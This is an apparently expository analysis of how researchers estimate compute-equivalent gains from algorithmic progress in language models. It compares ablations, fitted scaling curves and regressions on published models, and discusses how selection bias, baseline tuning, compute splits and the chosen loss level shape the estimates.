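Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and rotary encoding represents word order. The FlashAttention result gives a rough idea of the measurement error. FlashAttention uses a chip's memory more efficiently without changing what the model computes, so its true gain in operations should be 1. The measured gain of 1.06 suggests that this setup can't reliably detect gains of a few percent. FlashAttention did cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but a gain defined in operations doesn't count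 time saved this way.

When a variant never reached the target loss, Sanderson and colleagues instead used the lowest loss it did reach and checked how soon the unmodified model had reached that loss. This is a reasonable way to estimate the gain, but the gains in a single column then refer to different levels of loss.

The last two figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. The model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the unmodified model's lowest loss of 3.542. It must therefore have passed the target within 50,000 steps, which means a gain of at least 1, but the published figure is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, with a loss of 3.535 and a gain of 0.93. These two gains are weak evidence that either technique still increased the compute needed at that size.

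Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a much smaller transformer, with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant and compared compute at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could reach. This avoids the need for a second target, but it means that the weakest variant sets the level for all the others. They found these gains:

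- 1.87 for normalizing before each attention step instead of after it
- 1.67 for the AdamW optimizer over plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD)
- 1.44 for rotary over sinusoidal position encoding
- 1.17 for the SwiGLU activation function over the older GeLU
- 1.09 for RMSNorm over standard layer normalization
- less than 1.05 between three common learning-rate schedules

Every component tested gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. But a loss of 5.3 is very high. A transformer reaches it with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, about one ten-millionth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of a notable model in 2023. The ablations alone can't show whether the gains stay the same at larger scales.

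### Fitting a curve to each recipe

For evidence about scale, researchers need several runs of each recipe, so that they can fit a scaling curve to each, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the LSTM and the transformer. At any chosen loss L, a fitted curve gives the compute its recipe needs:

C = [A / (L − E)]^(1/α)

Comparing the two recipes at many values of L gives the whole CEG function, which a single pair of runs can't provide.

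Gundlach and colleagues applied both procedures to the same models and data and got different answers. At a loss of 5.3, the fitted curves gave their modern transformer a 1.33-fold gain over the retro version, while individual training runs gave 2.7. Against the LSTM, the fitted curves gave 7.9 and the individual runs 5.9.

Part of the difference may come from the learning-rate schedule. A run of fixed length passes through a loss of 5.3 on its way to a lower one, often while the learning rate is still high. A shorter run whose schedule ended sooner might have reached 5.3 with less compute. Hernandez and Brown found this effect when they smoothed their schedules. It may not affect the modern and retro transformers equally, since they use different schedules. A curve fitted to the best results across many sizes depends less on where any one run was in its schedule.

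However, the gains of 1.33 and 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 come from extending the fitted curves below the range used to fit them. Gundlach and colleagues fitted only results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, but by those fits both transformers reach 5.3 at little more than 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the LSTM reaches it just below 10¹⁶. The individual runs did pass through 5.3, so they are more direct evidence at that loss.

The choice also affects Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that the components overlap. They base it on comparing the combined gain of 1.33 with 3.55, the product of the separate component gains. Their combined figure comes from fitted curves, but their component figures come from individual runs. If they had used individual runs throughout, they would have compared 3.55 with 2.7, a much smaller shortfall.

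Rounding can also hide a small gain. The published constants for the modern and retro transformers have exponents rounded to three decimal places, and they give a gain of 0.98 instead of 1.33. Anyone who recalculates a gain from a paper's rounded constants could mistake a modest improvement for a loss of efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues report narrow 95% intervals for their exponents, at most ±0.001, but these cover only the scatter of the results around the curve. The team expects larger errors from poorly chosen training settings, which would move a whole curve. For example, researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam-type optimizers for training transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues needed those settings to get their figure of 1.67, and they found it almost impossible to scale up SGD training with batches larger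 than 128. If researchers tune the newer recipe more thoroughly than the baseline, the gain they measure includes the effect of the extra tuning.

Fitting scaling curves also takes a lot of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, even though the models had fewer than 30 million parameters. Nobody repeats such a series at the scale of the largest models just to measure how an abandoned training recipe would have performed.

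### Regression on published models

Researchers can avoid that expense by using historical data. They record the performance, training compute, amount of data and publication date of models that others trained over many years. They then estimate how much performance improves with compute, and how much it improves with publication date at fixed compute. Dividing the effect of a year by the effect of compute gives the amount of compute that a year of better methods is worth.

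Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this approach for image classifiers. They left out later reproductions of old models, which may have benefited from newer software. They estimated that better methods halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had found 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to that study's use of AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which was easy to reach.

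Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models. Other researchers or they themselves had tested each model on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their regression adds a growth factor to each term of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula:

L = E + A₁/(N × e^(g_N × t))^a + A₂/(D × e^(g_D × t))^b

Here t is the publication date in years after a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, so its doubling time is ln 2 / (g_N + g_D).

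Ho and colleagues preferred a version that sets E to zero, because their data couldn't determine it, and estimates A₁ and A₂ separately for each test. The central estimates are a = 0.068 and b = 0.040. Better methods alone shrink the parameter term by 0.4% a year and the data term by 3.6% a year. Dividing each rate by its exponent gives g_N = 0.06 and g_D = 0.90. Together these imply a doubling every 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months they report from resampling their data.

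The regression can't really support attributing nearly all the progress to better use of data, even though these numbers point that way. Neither yearly effect is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and resampled datasets that give a higher value for one tend to give a lower value for the other. Only the total is reasonably well determined, and even its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

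The widely quoted gain of 22,000 comes from extending this trend. Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023, though Gundlach and colleagues quote it for 2012 to 2023, the years the dataset covers. It amounts to about 14 doublings, so small errors in the doubling time change the result greatly. Over nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190, and one of 4.5 months gives 17 million. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000.

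Nobody trained a 2014 recipe on anything like 22,000 times its usual compute, so the researchers estimated how such a model would have performed by putting a 2014 date and a large N and D into the formula. The baseline curve at that scale therefore comes from the regression, and the researchers chose its shape in advance. If the old recipe would have levelled off, or improved more slowly than the formula assumes, the researchers could not tell from their data.

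### One architecture, several estimates

Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer alone. They added a constant to their regression that multiplies the predicted loss of the 103 transformers in the data but not of the 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. They estimated that the transformer lowered loss by 4.6%, with an interval of 3.0% to 7.0%. Achieving the same reduction with compute alone would take 7.2 times as much, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The fitted curve is so flat that an uncertainty of a few percentage points in loss corresponds to a wide range in compute.

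Other researchers have used different procedures to estimate what the transformer contributed.

| Source | Procedure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute at which a transformer matched Seq2Seq in translation | 61 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Total training compute of published translation models | 20 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Individual runs against an LSTM, at a loss of 5.3 | 5.9 |
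| Gundlach and colleagues | Fitted curves against an LSTM, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fitted curves against an LSTM, at a loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on published models, evaluated at 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 |

Some of the spread is expected because the baselines and tasks differ, and Gundlach and colleagues' figures also include improvements made to transformers since 2017. But the last row differs from the fitted curves for another reason. Gundlach and colleagues let each architecture have its own exponent, and their gain climbs steeply with scale. Ho and colleagues gave all architectures the same exponents, so their estimate could hardly grow with scale, and it rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Because of this constraint, their regression is poor evidence against a much larger gain at 10²⁵ FLOP.

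Published models also allow a more direct check. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that performed about as well as three well-known older ones and plotted how their training compute fell over time. Compute halved every 14.9 months at the performance level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months at that of GPT-2 and every 6.9 months at that of Gopher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, includes a similar check and also finds a very wide range, with annual improvement at fixed compute varying from 0.1 to 1.6 units on that scale. Each of these fitted lines rests on only a few models, and a single unusual model can change the slope completely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions a case that implied a 30,000-fold gain in one year.

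A regression uses more of the data, but it can't easily separate causes that changed together, such as better methods and larger training runs. Better training text has the same effect in the formula as a better way of using text. Newer models also read longer passages at once, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that this could lower loss each year by 10% to 60% of the amount they attribute to better methods.

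### Selection bias in the historical estimates

The regression also assumes that everyone who publishes a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can badly distort the result, because some developers have better methods than others and decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

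If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models have low losses for both reasons. The regression includes data but not the quality of each developer's methods, so it overestimates the benefit of adding data. The gain from a year of progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by the benefit of data, so the estimate of progress comes out too low. If the developers with the best methods use less data, perhaps because they can win without it, the estimate is too high. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible and doesn't claim to know which one dominates.

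To work out the size of the error, Whitfill simplifies the formula to a single data term with no irreducible loss. Let c be the covariance between log dataset size and the unobserved quality of a developer's methods, and let v be the variance in log dataset size that remains after removing its trend over time. With enough data, the regression's estimate of the exponent b approaches

b × (1 + c/v)

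If g is the true rate of progress in methods and s is the rate at which datasets grew, rearranging Whitfill's result gives

estimated g + s = (true g + s) × v/(v + c)

The errors in the estimated exponent and the estimated growth run in opposite directions and cancel, so the regression still matches the overall fall in loss. It can fit the historical trend well and still give a wrong estimate of how much of that trend came from better methods.

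Whitfill simulated this using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, which nobody has measured.

There is some evidence that the historical estimate is too high. Whitfill puts b at about 0.37 based on controlled experiments, where researchers choose how much data each model gets, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. If the experimental value is right and the yearly fall in loss stays the same, the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Because that factor applies to the growth rate and not to the total, a gain of 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about 3.

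Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. By the formula above, an exponent nine times too small makes the estimated g + s nine times too large. The regression estimates g = 0.9 for data, so the true g would be (0.9 + s)/9 − s. If datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, that is negative, which would mean methods were getting worse. The training sets of language models grew much faster than that. Ho and colleagues suggest that their exponents may also be low because most of their models fall in a range of compute where it is hard to tell a steep curve from a shallow one.

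The objection still has force in a weaker form. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's post for Epoch AI, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the language-model estimate in a paper Ho co-authored. The post still defends progress of several times a year, because different approaches and individual cases point to similar rates.

Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which researchers set the compute themselves, as they do when they train to a threshold or fit paired curves. Researchers using historical data would need something that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of the developers' methods, perhaps a chip shortage that hit some companies harder than others.

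## Choosing the baseline recipe

A baseline described only as "the LSTM" or "AdamW" is incomplete. The measured gain also depends on the learning rate and other settings, the split of compute between parameters and tokens, and the recipe's other components. Reasonable researchers choose these differently, and their choices can change the gain by a factor of two or more.

### Tuning the baseline

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Developers of newer optimizers have mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW on transformers with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

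Many earlier claims of faster optimizers relied on an AdamW baseline with settings copied from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as the copied recipe might therefore be no faster than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

To avoid this, they tuned every optimizer by the same procedure. They changed one setting at a time, tried each value on a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by that much. For AdamW this covered eight settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step). They ran the full search at six combinations of model size and amount of data. At six more, they retuned only the settings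 that mattered and whose best values changed with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they extrapolated the best settings from smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the extrapolated settings.

They then fitted AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens at each model size. The speedup is measured at the newer optimizer's final loss. It is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach that loss, divided by the number the newer optimizer used. Because the model size is the same, this is also a ratio of compute, excluding the optimizer's own calculations.

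No optimizer had a gain above about 1.4. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of one number at a time. Their gains were about 1.3 to 1.4 on small models but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately for their own comparison, and the gain of 1.4 they claimed was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

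Tuning matters this much because scaling curves are so flat. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by 2%, and Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% change in compute.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much of one published gain came from tuning. The new method weakens Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls, while the baseline keeps the decay setting constant. When both methods used the same settings, the gain was 1.52. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, the gain was 1.03. The shared settings applied too much decay for both methods but hurt the baseline more.

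These models had only 1.9 million active parameters (the ones a model uses on each token). In larger models, up to 15 million active parameters, the difference in loss under shared settings shrank, while the difference after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte. Someone who compared the models only under shared settings would have concluded that the method was becoming less useful with scale. But the evidence that the tuned difference grows is weak, because Xin ran each setting only once at the larger sizes and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested.

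Poor tuning of the newer recipe makes its gain look smaller. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as models get wider, and applied suitable rules to both AdamW and its competitors. The optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo then had gains of around 1.4 at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead reused the small model's settings for the newer optimizers at larger sizes, the gains quickly disappeared. Even scaling Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW left a gain below 1.1 at the largest size.

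At just over a billion parameters, one careful group found a gain of 1.1 for Muon and another found 1.4, both below the factor of 2 originally claimed. Qiu and colleagues think the likely reason for the difference is the choice of settings for large models, but the experiments also used different data, batch sizes and amounts of training. Their explanation gets some support from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, in which Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed. Muon then had a gain of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 1.1 under ordinary weight decay. Some of the decline with scale therefore seems to come from how researchers handled weight decay.

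Equal tuning can also mean an equal number of attempts, which may not find the best settings for both optimizers. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons of test loss. But a user who could try only one randomly chosen setting for each optimizer would fall short of the best available setting by an average of 13.7% with Muon and 7.5% with AdamW, on a measure of validation performance over the whole run. The gain from switching to Muon is therefore smaller for someone who can't tune it.

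### Past practice or present knowledge

A researcher who uses an old recipe as the baseline also has to decide whether to update its settings. An LSTM recipe from 2012 or 2017, for example, can be used exactly as it was then, or its settings can first be improved using what researchers have since learned about training.

Gundlach and colleagues mostly did the second. Their LSTM architecture was available in 2012, and they took many of its settings from a strong 2017 recipe. But they trained it with AdamW and a modern learning-rate schedule on a large sample of web text. They also removed the 2017 recipe's dropout, which had raised the reducible loss from 4.0 to 4.6 in their test. With the LSTM's scaling exponent of 0.067, making up that difference would take (4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067), or about 8 times the compute. This figure is rough because the test covered a single model whose loss was above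 the range of the fitted curve, but keeping dropout could have made the transformer's gain several times larger.

They also chose the stronger baseline by using one LSTM layer instead of two. The two-layer version had a higher loss and a shallower scaling curve, so the transformer's measured advantage would have been larger and would have grown faster. They made a similar choice when they measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW over SGD, using the small batches that suit SGD. With large batches, the gain would have been much bigger.

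Comparing a new idea against a retuned baseline measures how much it adds for someone who already knows how to run the old method well. A developer choosing between two optimizers today needs this comparison. Comparing against the baseline as its original users ran it measures how far practice has advanced, including what people learned about settings. A historian of AI progress may want to count that learning, since it reduced the compute developers needed.

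Estimates from the two approaches aren't directly comparable. Ho and colleagues' regression uses models as their developers published them, so its gain of 22,000 includes improvements in tuning. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 leaves out much of that improvement because they gave the LSTM modern settings. They suggest that the 6.5-fold difference between the totals could come from factors such as better data, better tokenizers and innovations they didn't test. Better tuning could also explain some of it.

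Patel and Han retrained old recipes for Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They fitted learning rates for nearly all of the recipes and searched for the best split between parameters and tokens for every combination. GPT-2's 2019 recipe therefore got a compute-optimal split, which its designers didn't have. With the older recipes tuned this way, six years of changes to the model recipe gave a gain of only 3.7. Patel and Han caution that their results depend heavily on which recipe they chose to represent each year. The low figure also reflects the small scale of the runs, where some later innovations have little effect.

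### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

Two recipes can have the same architecture and optimizer and still differ greatly in efficiency, because they divide compute differently. Gundlach and colleagues' gain of 3.7 from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With a compute budget of C, Kaplan's rule sets

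N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these into the loss formula gives the loss L that a developer following the rule would reach. A developer with the best split needs only 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.51 FLOP to reach the same loss. The exponent 6.51 is 1/α for Hoffmann and colleagues' curve. The compute-equivalent gain from correcting the split is therefore

M(C) = C × (L − 1.69)^6.51 / (5.4 × 10¹⁹)

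At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The parameter term of the loss is 0.094 and the token term is 0.433, so most of the reducible loss of 0.526 comes from having too little data. The best split, about 3.2 billion parameters and 183 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which gives the gain of 3.7.

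| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter | Gain from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 6.2 billion | 23 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.3 | 7.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues also give a shorter approximation for large budgets, M ≈ 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508. It leaves out the parameter term, which still matters at 10²³ FLOP, so it gives 3.0 there instead of 7.3. The approximation comes within 10% of the full formula only above roughly 10²⁹ FLOP, so the full formula is the better choice for estimating the gain for an existing model.

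The result doesn't depend much on the exact optimum, because only large departures from the best split require much more compute. The best split in the example has 57 tokens per parameter, but a developer using the usual 20 would need only slightly more compute, and the gain would be 3.4 instead of 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues similarly observed that, under their own loss formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

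More seriously, developers may not have followed Kaplan's rule. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, developers trained most large models of the time on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. A developer who used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens would have had a model with about 7 billion parameters. By the same loss formula, switching from that split to the best one would save only about 2% of the compute. The gain of 3.7 would then be almost entirely a gain over a practice that nobody followed at that scale.

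Gopher's compute was poorly split between parameters and training data, and the formula gives a gain of 3.9 for correcting this. Under Kaplan's rule, a model with Gopher's compute budget would have had about 720 billion parameters, and the gain over that hypothetical model is 13. The gain from correcting the split is therefore more than three times as large when the baseline is the published rule rather than the actual model.

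### Overtrained baselines

Overtrained models depart from the compute-optimal split in the other direction. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Gemma 7B, trained on 6 trillion. That is about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter. If either is the baseline, a newer recipe gets credit for the extra compute that overtraining requires.

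The size of this effect follows from the loss formula. As before, suppose that both exponents are 0.31 and the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter. Let m be the model's tokens per parameter divided by the optimum. The model then needs more compute than an optimal one by a factor of

h = [(m^0.155 + m^(−0.155)) / 2]^6.45

Training at ten times the optimal ratio gives h = 1.5, and training at fifty times gives h = 3.1. The estimated h is 1.7 for Llama 2 7B and 2.8 for Gemma 7B. A compute-optimal model with a true gain of 2 would appear to have a gain of 5.6 (2 × 2.8) over a baseline trained like Gemma 7B.

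If both recipes are equally overtrained, the penalties for overtraining cancel. If only the newer recipe is overtrained, its gain looks too small. Comparing a series of increasingly overtrained models with a fixed compute-optimal baseline could therefore hide some progress over time, because each model's gain would be understated by more than the last.

Training at a fixed but suboptimal number of tokens per parameter carries about the same penalty at every scale. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) supports this with experiments in which log-log plots of reducible loss against compute are parallel lines for different ratios. The waste from Kaplan's rule grows with compute because the rule lowers the ratio as models get larger.

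The best ratio can also change with the optimizer. Qiu and colleagues found an optimum of 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon on their data, but they ran their main comparison at 20 for both. This puts Muon further from its optimum than AdamW is from its own, but by the formula above the difference in penalty is only about 4%, which is small compared with a gain of 1.4.

### Testing a component inside a modern recipe

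An ablation usually starts with a modern recipe and replaces one component with its older version. The measured gain then depends on the recipe's other modern components, so multiplying the gains from several ablations can overstate the progress from the old recipe to the new one.

Gundlach and colleagues' modern and retro transformers differ in four components. The gains for the individual components multiply to 3.55, but replacing all four together gave a gain of 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the LSTM-to-retro gain by the four component gains predicted a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

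They explain the shortfall by analogy with a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Comparing a modern engine with it in the modern car would overstate the modern engine's value. An older normalization method may likewise do worse among modern components than in the transformer it was designed for.

The choice of baseline recipe affects the calculated gain. Suppose reaching a given loss takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with an old recipe, 3 × 10¹⁸ with either of two new components added, and 10¹⁸ with both.

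| Procedure | Gain from component A | Gain from component B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each one from the new recipe | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Add each one to the old recipe | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| Add A to the old recipe, then add B | 1.33 | 3 | 4 |

The true combined gain is 4. Removing components from the new recipe overstates it by a factor of 2.25, and adding them separately to the old recipe understates it by the same factor. With two components, the two methods are always off by the same factor in opposite directions. Adding components one after another gives the right total, but the gain credited to each depends on the order. If B were added first, it would be credited with 1.33 and A with 3.

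The two comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear that real components interact this strongly. The predicted 21.7 is 3.55 multiplied by about 6.1 for the move from the LSTM to the retro transformer, and the measured 7.9 is 1.33 multiplied by about 5.9. Since 6.1 and 5.9 are nearly equal, almost all of the second shortfall is the first one, 3.55 against 1.33, counted again. The first shortfall also shrinks from a factor of 2.7 to 1.3 if the combined gain comes from individual training runs, as the component gains do.

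Sanderson and colleagues instead added components to an old GPT-2 recipe. At about 50 million parameters, the separate gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65, and the combined gain from using all three was 3.48. At about 110 million, the product is 1.92 and the combined gain was 1.80. The combined gains are close to the products, so components don't always interact strongly.

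### A fixed or a moving baseline

To measure progress over several years, a researcher can compare every new model with a single old recipe or compare each model with a more recent one. When the scaling exponents differ, the two approaches can give very different rates of progress.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how the choice of baseline affects measured progress with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers. All of them use the same recipe, but each year's model is trained with more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

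This example includes no new inventions after the first year, so the growth in the gain comes from the difference in scaling exponents. If compute grows by a factor of k each year, the gain at the new level grows by a factor of k^(α′/α − 1). For the fitted transformer and LSTM exponents, the power is 0.39, so compute growth of about 3.5 times a year produces the 63% yearly growth in the gain. Against a dense transformer with the same exponent as the newer models, the power is zero and the gain stays constant. A baseline that follows Kaplan's rule also creates apparent growth, because the rule wastes more compute at larger scales.

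The growth measured against LSTMs is real in the sense that a developer still using them would fall further behind each year, but it doesn't measure how quickly researchers are finding new methods. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend to a period of constant compute would predict progress that wouldn't happen.

The figure of zero assumes that the gain from mixture-of-experts models is constant, which may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues set this gain at 2, based on a review of earlier papers. Forethought cites two other papers in which the gain over dense models increases with compute, with estimates of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but if either paper is right about the trend, the same series of models would also show growth against dense transformers.

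A recent baseline is better for checking whether researchers are still making discoveries, while an old one is better for measuring the total advantage over past methods. In both cases, a growth rate means little unless it is reported with the baseline and how much the compute of the newer models grew.

### Multiplying successive gains

Researchers often have separate measurements of the gain from each step in a series, such as from recipe P to recipe Q and from Q to R. Multiplying these gains gives the gain from P to R only if both refer to the same performance level.

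Let f₁ be the CEG function from P to Q and f₂ the one from Q to R. A run of P with compute C matches a run of Q with C/f₁(C), so the second gain has to start from that smaller run:

f(C) = f₁(C) × f₂(C/f₁(C))

If f₂ is constant, the starting point doesn't matter and the gains multiply. Otherwise, using f₂(C) instead of f₂(C/f₁(C)) compares the second pair of recipes at a different level of performance.

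Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves for the LSTM, the retro transformer and the modern transformer provide an example. An LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP matches a retro transformer trained with 8.1 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 124. The modern transformer reaches that same loss with 5.6 × 10¹⁸, a further gain of 1.44. The product is 178, which equals the direct gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer. But if the second comparison starts from a retro transformer trained with 10²¹ FLOP, its gain is 1.77 and the product is 219, or 23% too high. (The constants are rounded, so these numbers illustrate the arithmetic better than they measure the transformers.)

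The same problem affects how Gundlach and colleagues divide credit for the gain of 1,309 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They assign a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule and a factor of 3.7 to correcting the split, and these multiply to about 1,300. But the 3.7 applies at the loss that Kaplan's rule reaches with that compute, while the 1,309 appears to apply at the lower loss that the best split reaches. At that lower loss, correcting the split gives a gain of 7.1, almost twice the factor they assign, so about 184 is left for the move from LSTMs.

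The middle recipe also has to be the same in both measurements. If one paper tunes Q carefully to show that it beats P, and another compares R with a poorly tuned Q, the product includes the difference in tuning as if it were progress. These errors compound, so multiplying ten gains that are each 20% too high gives about six times the true value.

A direct comparison between the first and last recipes avoids these problems when researchers can run one. Patel and Han measured a gain of 12.0 from six years of better data and 3.7 from six years of better model recipes, which multiply to 44. When they compared the 2019 model and data directly with those of 2025, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 over the six years. They also found that separate contributions from model and data explain 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, and concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly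 independent. This is consistent with the lower direct gain, because contributions that add up in benchmark points multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

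## Choosing the performance measure and level

Researchers calculate a compute-equivalent gain by converting a difference in performance into compute, which magnifies the difference. The result depends on how they measure performance and how good the compared models are. Published estimates for the same few years of progress differ by a factor of ten, partly for these reasons.

### From loss to compute

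For small cuts in reducible loss, the percentage increase in compute is about 1/α times the percentage cut. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, cutting reducible loss by 1% requires about 11% more compute for transformers (α = 0.093) and about 15% more for LSTMs (α = 0.067). These percentages compound for larger cuts. The table gives the compute factor for these two exponents and for the steeper curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted.

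| Cut in reducible loss | α = 0.154 | α = 0.093 | α = 0.067 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 2% | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.74 | 2.15 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 11 | 28 |

When the baseline's scaling curve is flatter, it takes more extra compute to match the same improvement in performance. A high gain can therefore mean that the new recipe is very good, or just that the baseline improves little with extra compute.

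Researchers usually report total loss, which includes the irreducible part. As models improve, 1% of total loss becomes a larger share of the reducible part. On the fitted transformer curve, a 1% reduction in total loss is equivalent to 22% more compute at 10¹⁷ FLOP, where the loss is 4.16, and 47% more at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the loss is 2.66. Measurements at large scale therefore have to be more precise. A loss difference of 0.003, the smallest that Wen and colleagues acted on when they tuned optimizers, corresponds to 1.4% of compute at the smaller scale and 4.4% at the larger one.

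### The gain at two levels of loss

On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3) and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5 (a total loss of 4.4). The difference comes entirely from the choice of level, since both gains are calculated from the same curves.

If both recipes reach the same reducible loss r, the ratio of their compute is

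G(r) = [A^(1/α) / A′^(1/α′)] × r^(1/α′ − 1/α)

where A and α belong to the LSTM and A′ and α′ to the transformer. The power of r is 10.75 − 14.93, or about −4.2, so every 10% drop in reducible loss multiplies the gain by 1.55. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 should multiply it by 3.6, and the published figures differ by a factor of 3.7. A researcher who doesn't know whether two recipes have equal exponents can check by measuring the gain at two well-separated levels.

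The lower loss is closer to what useful models reach, but the evidence for the gain there is weaker. An LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a total loss of 4.4, several times more than the largest LSTM run used, so the gain of 29 relies on extrapolating the LSTM's curve.

The level also affects how algorithmic progress compares with progress in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls to perhaps 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They estimate that Moore's law gave a 32-fold improvement over ten years. By these estimates, better methods contributed far more than better chips for developers of large models, but somewhat less for someone training very small ones.

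### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Estimates of yearly progress also depend on whether researchers measure catching up with existing models or progress at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures catching up, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mainly covers the most capable models of each period and finds a gain of about sixfold a year.

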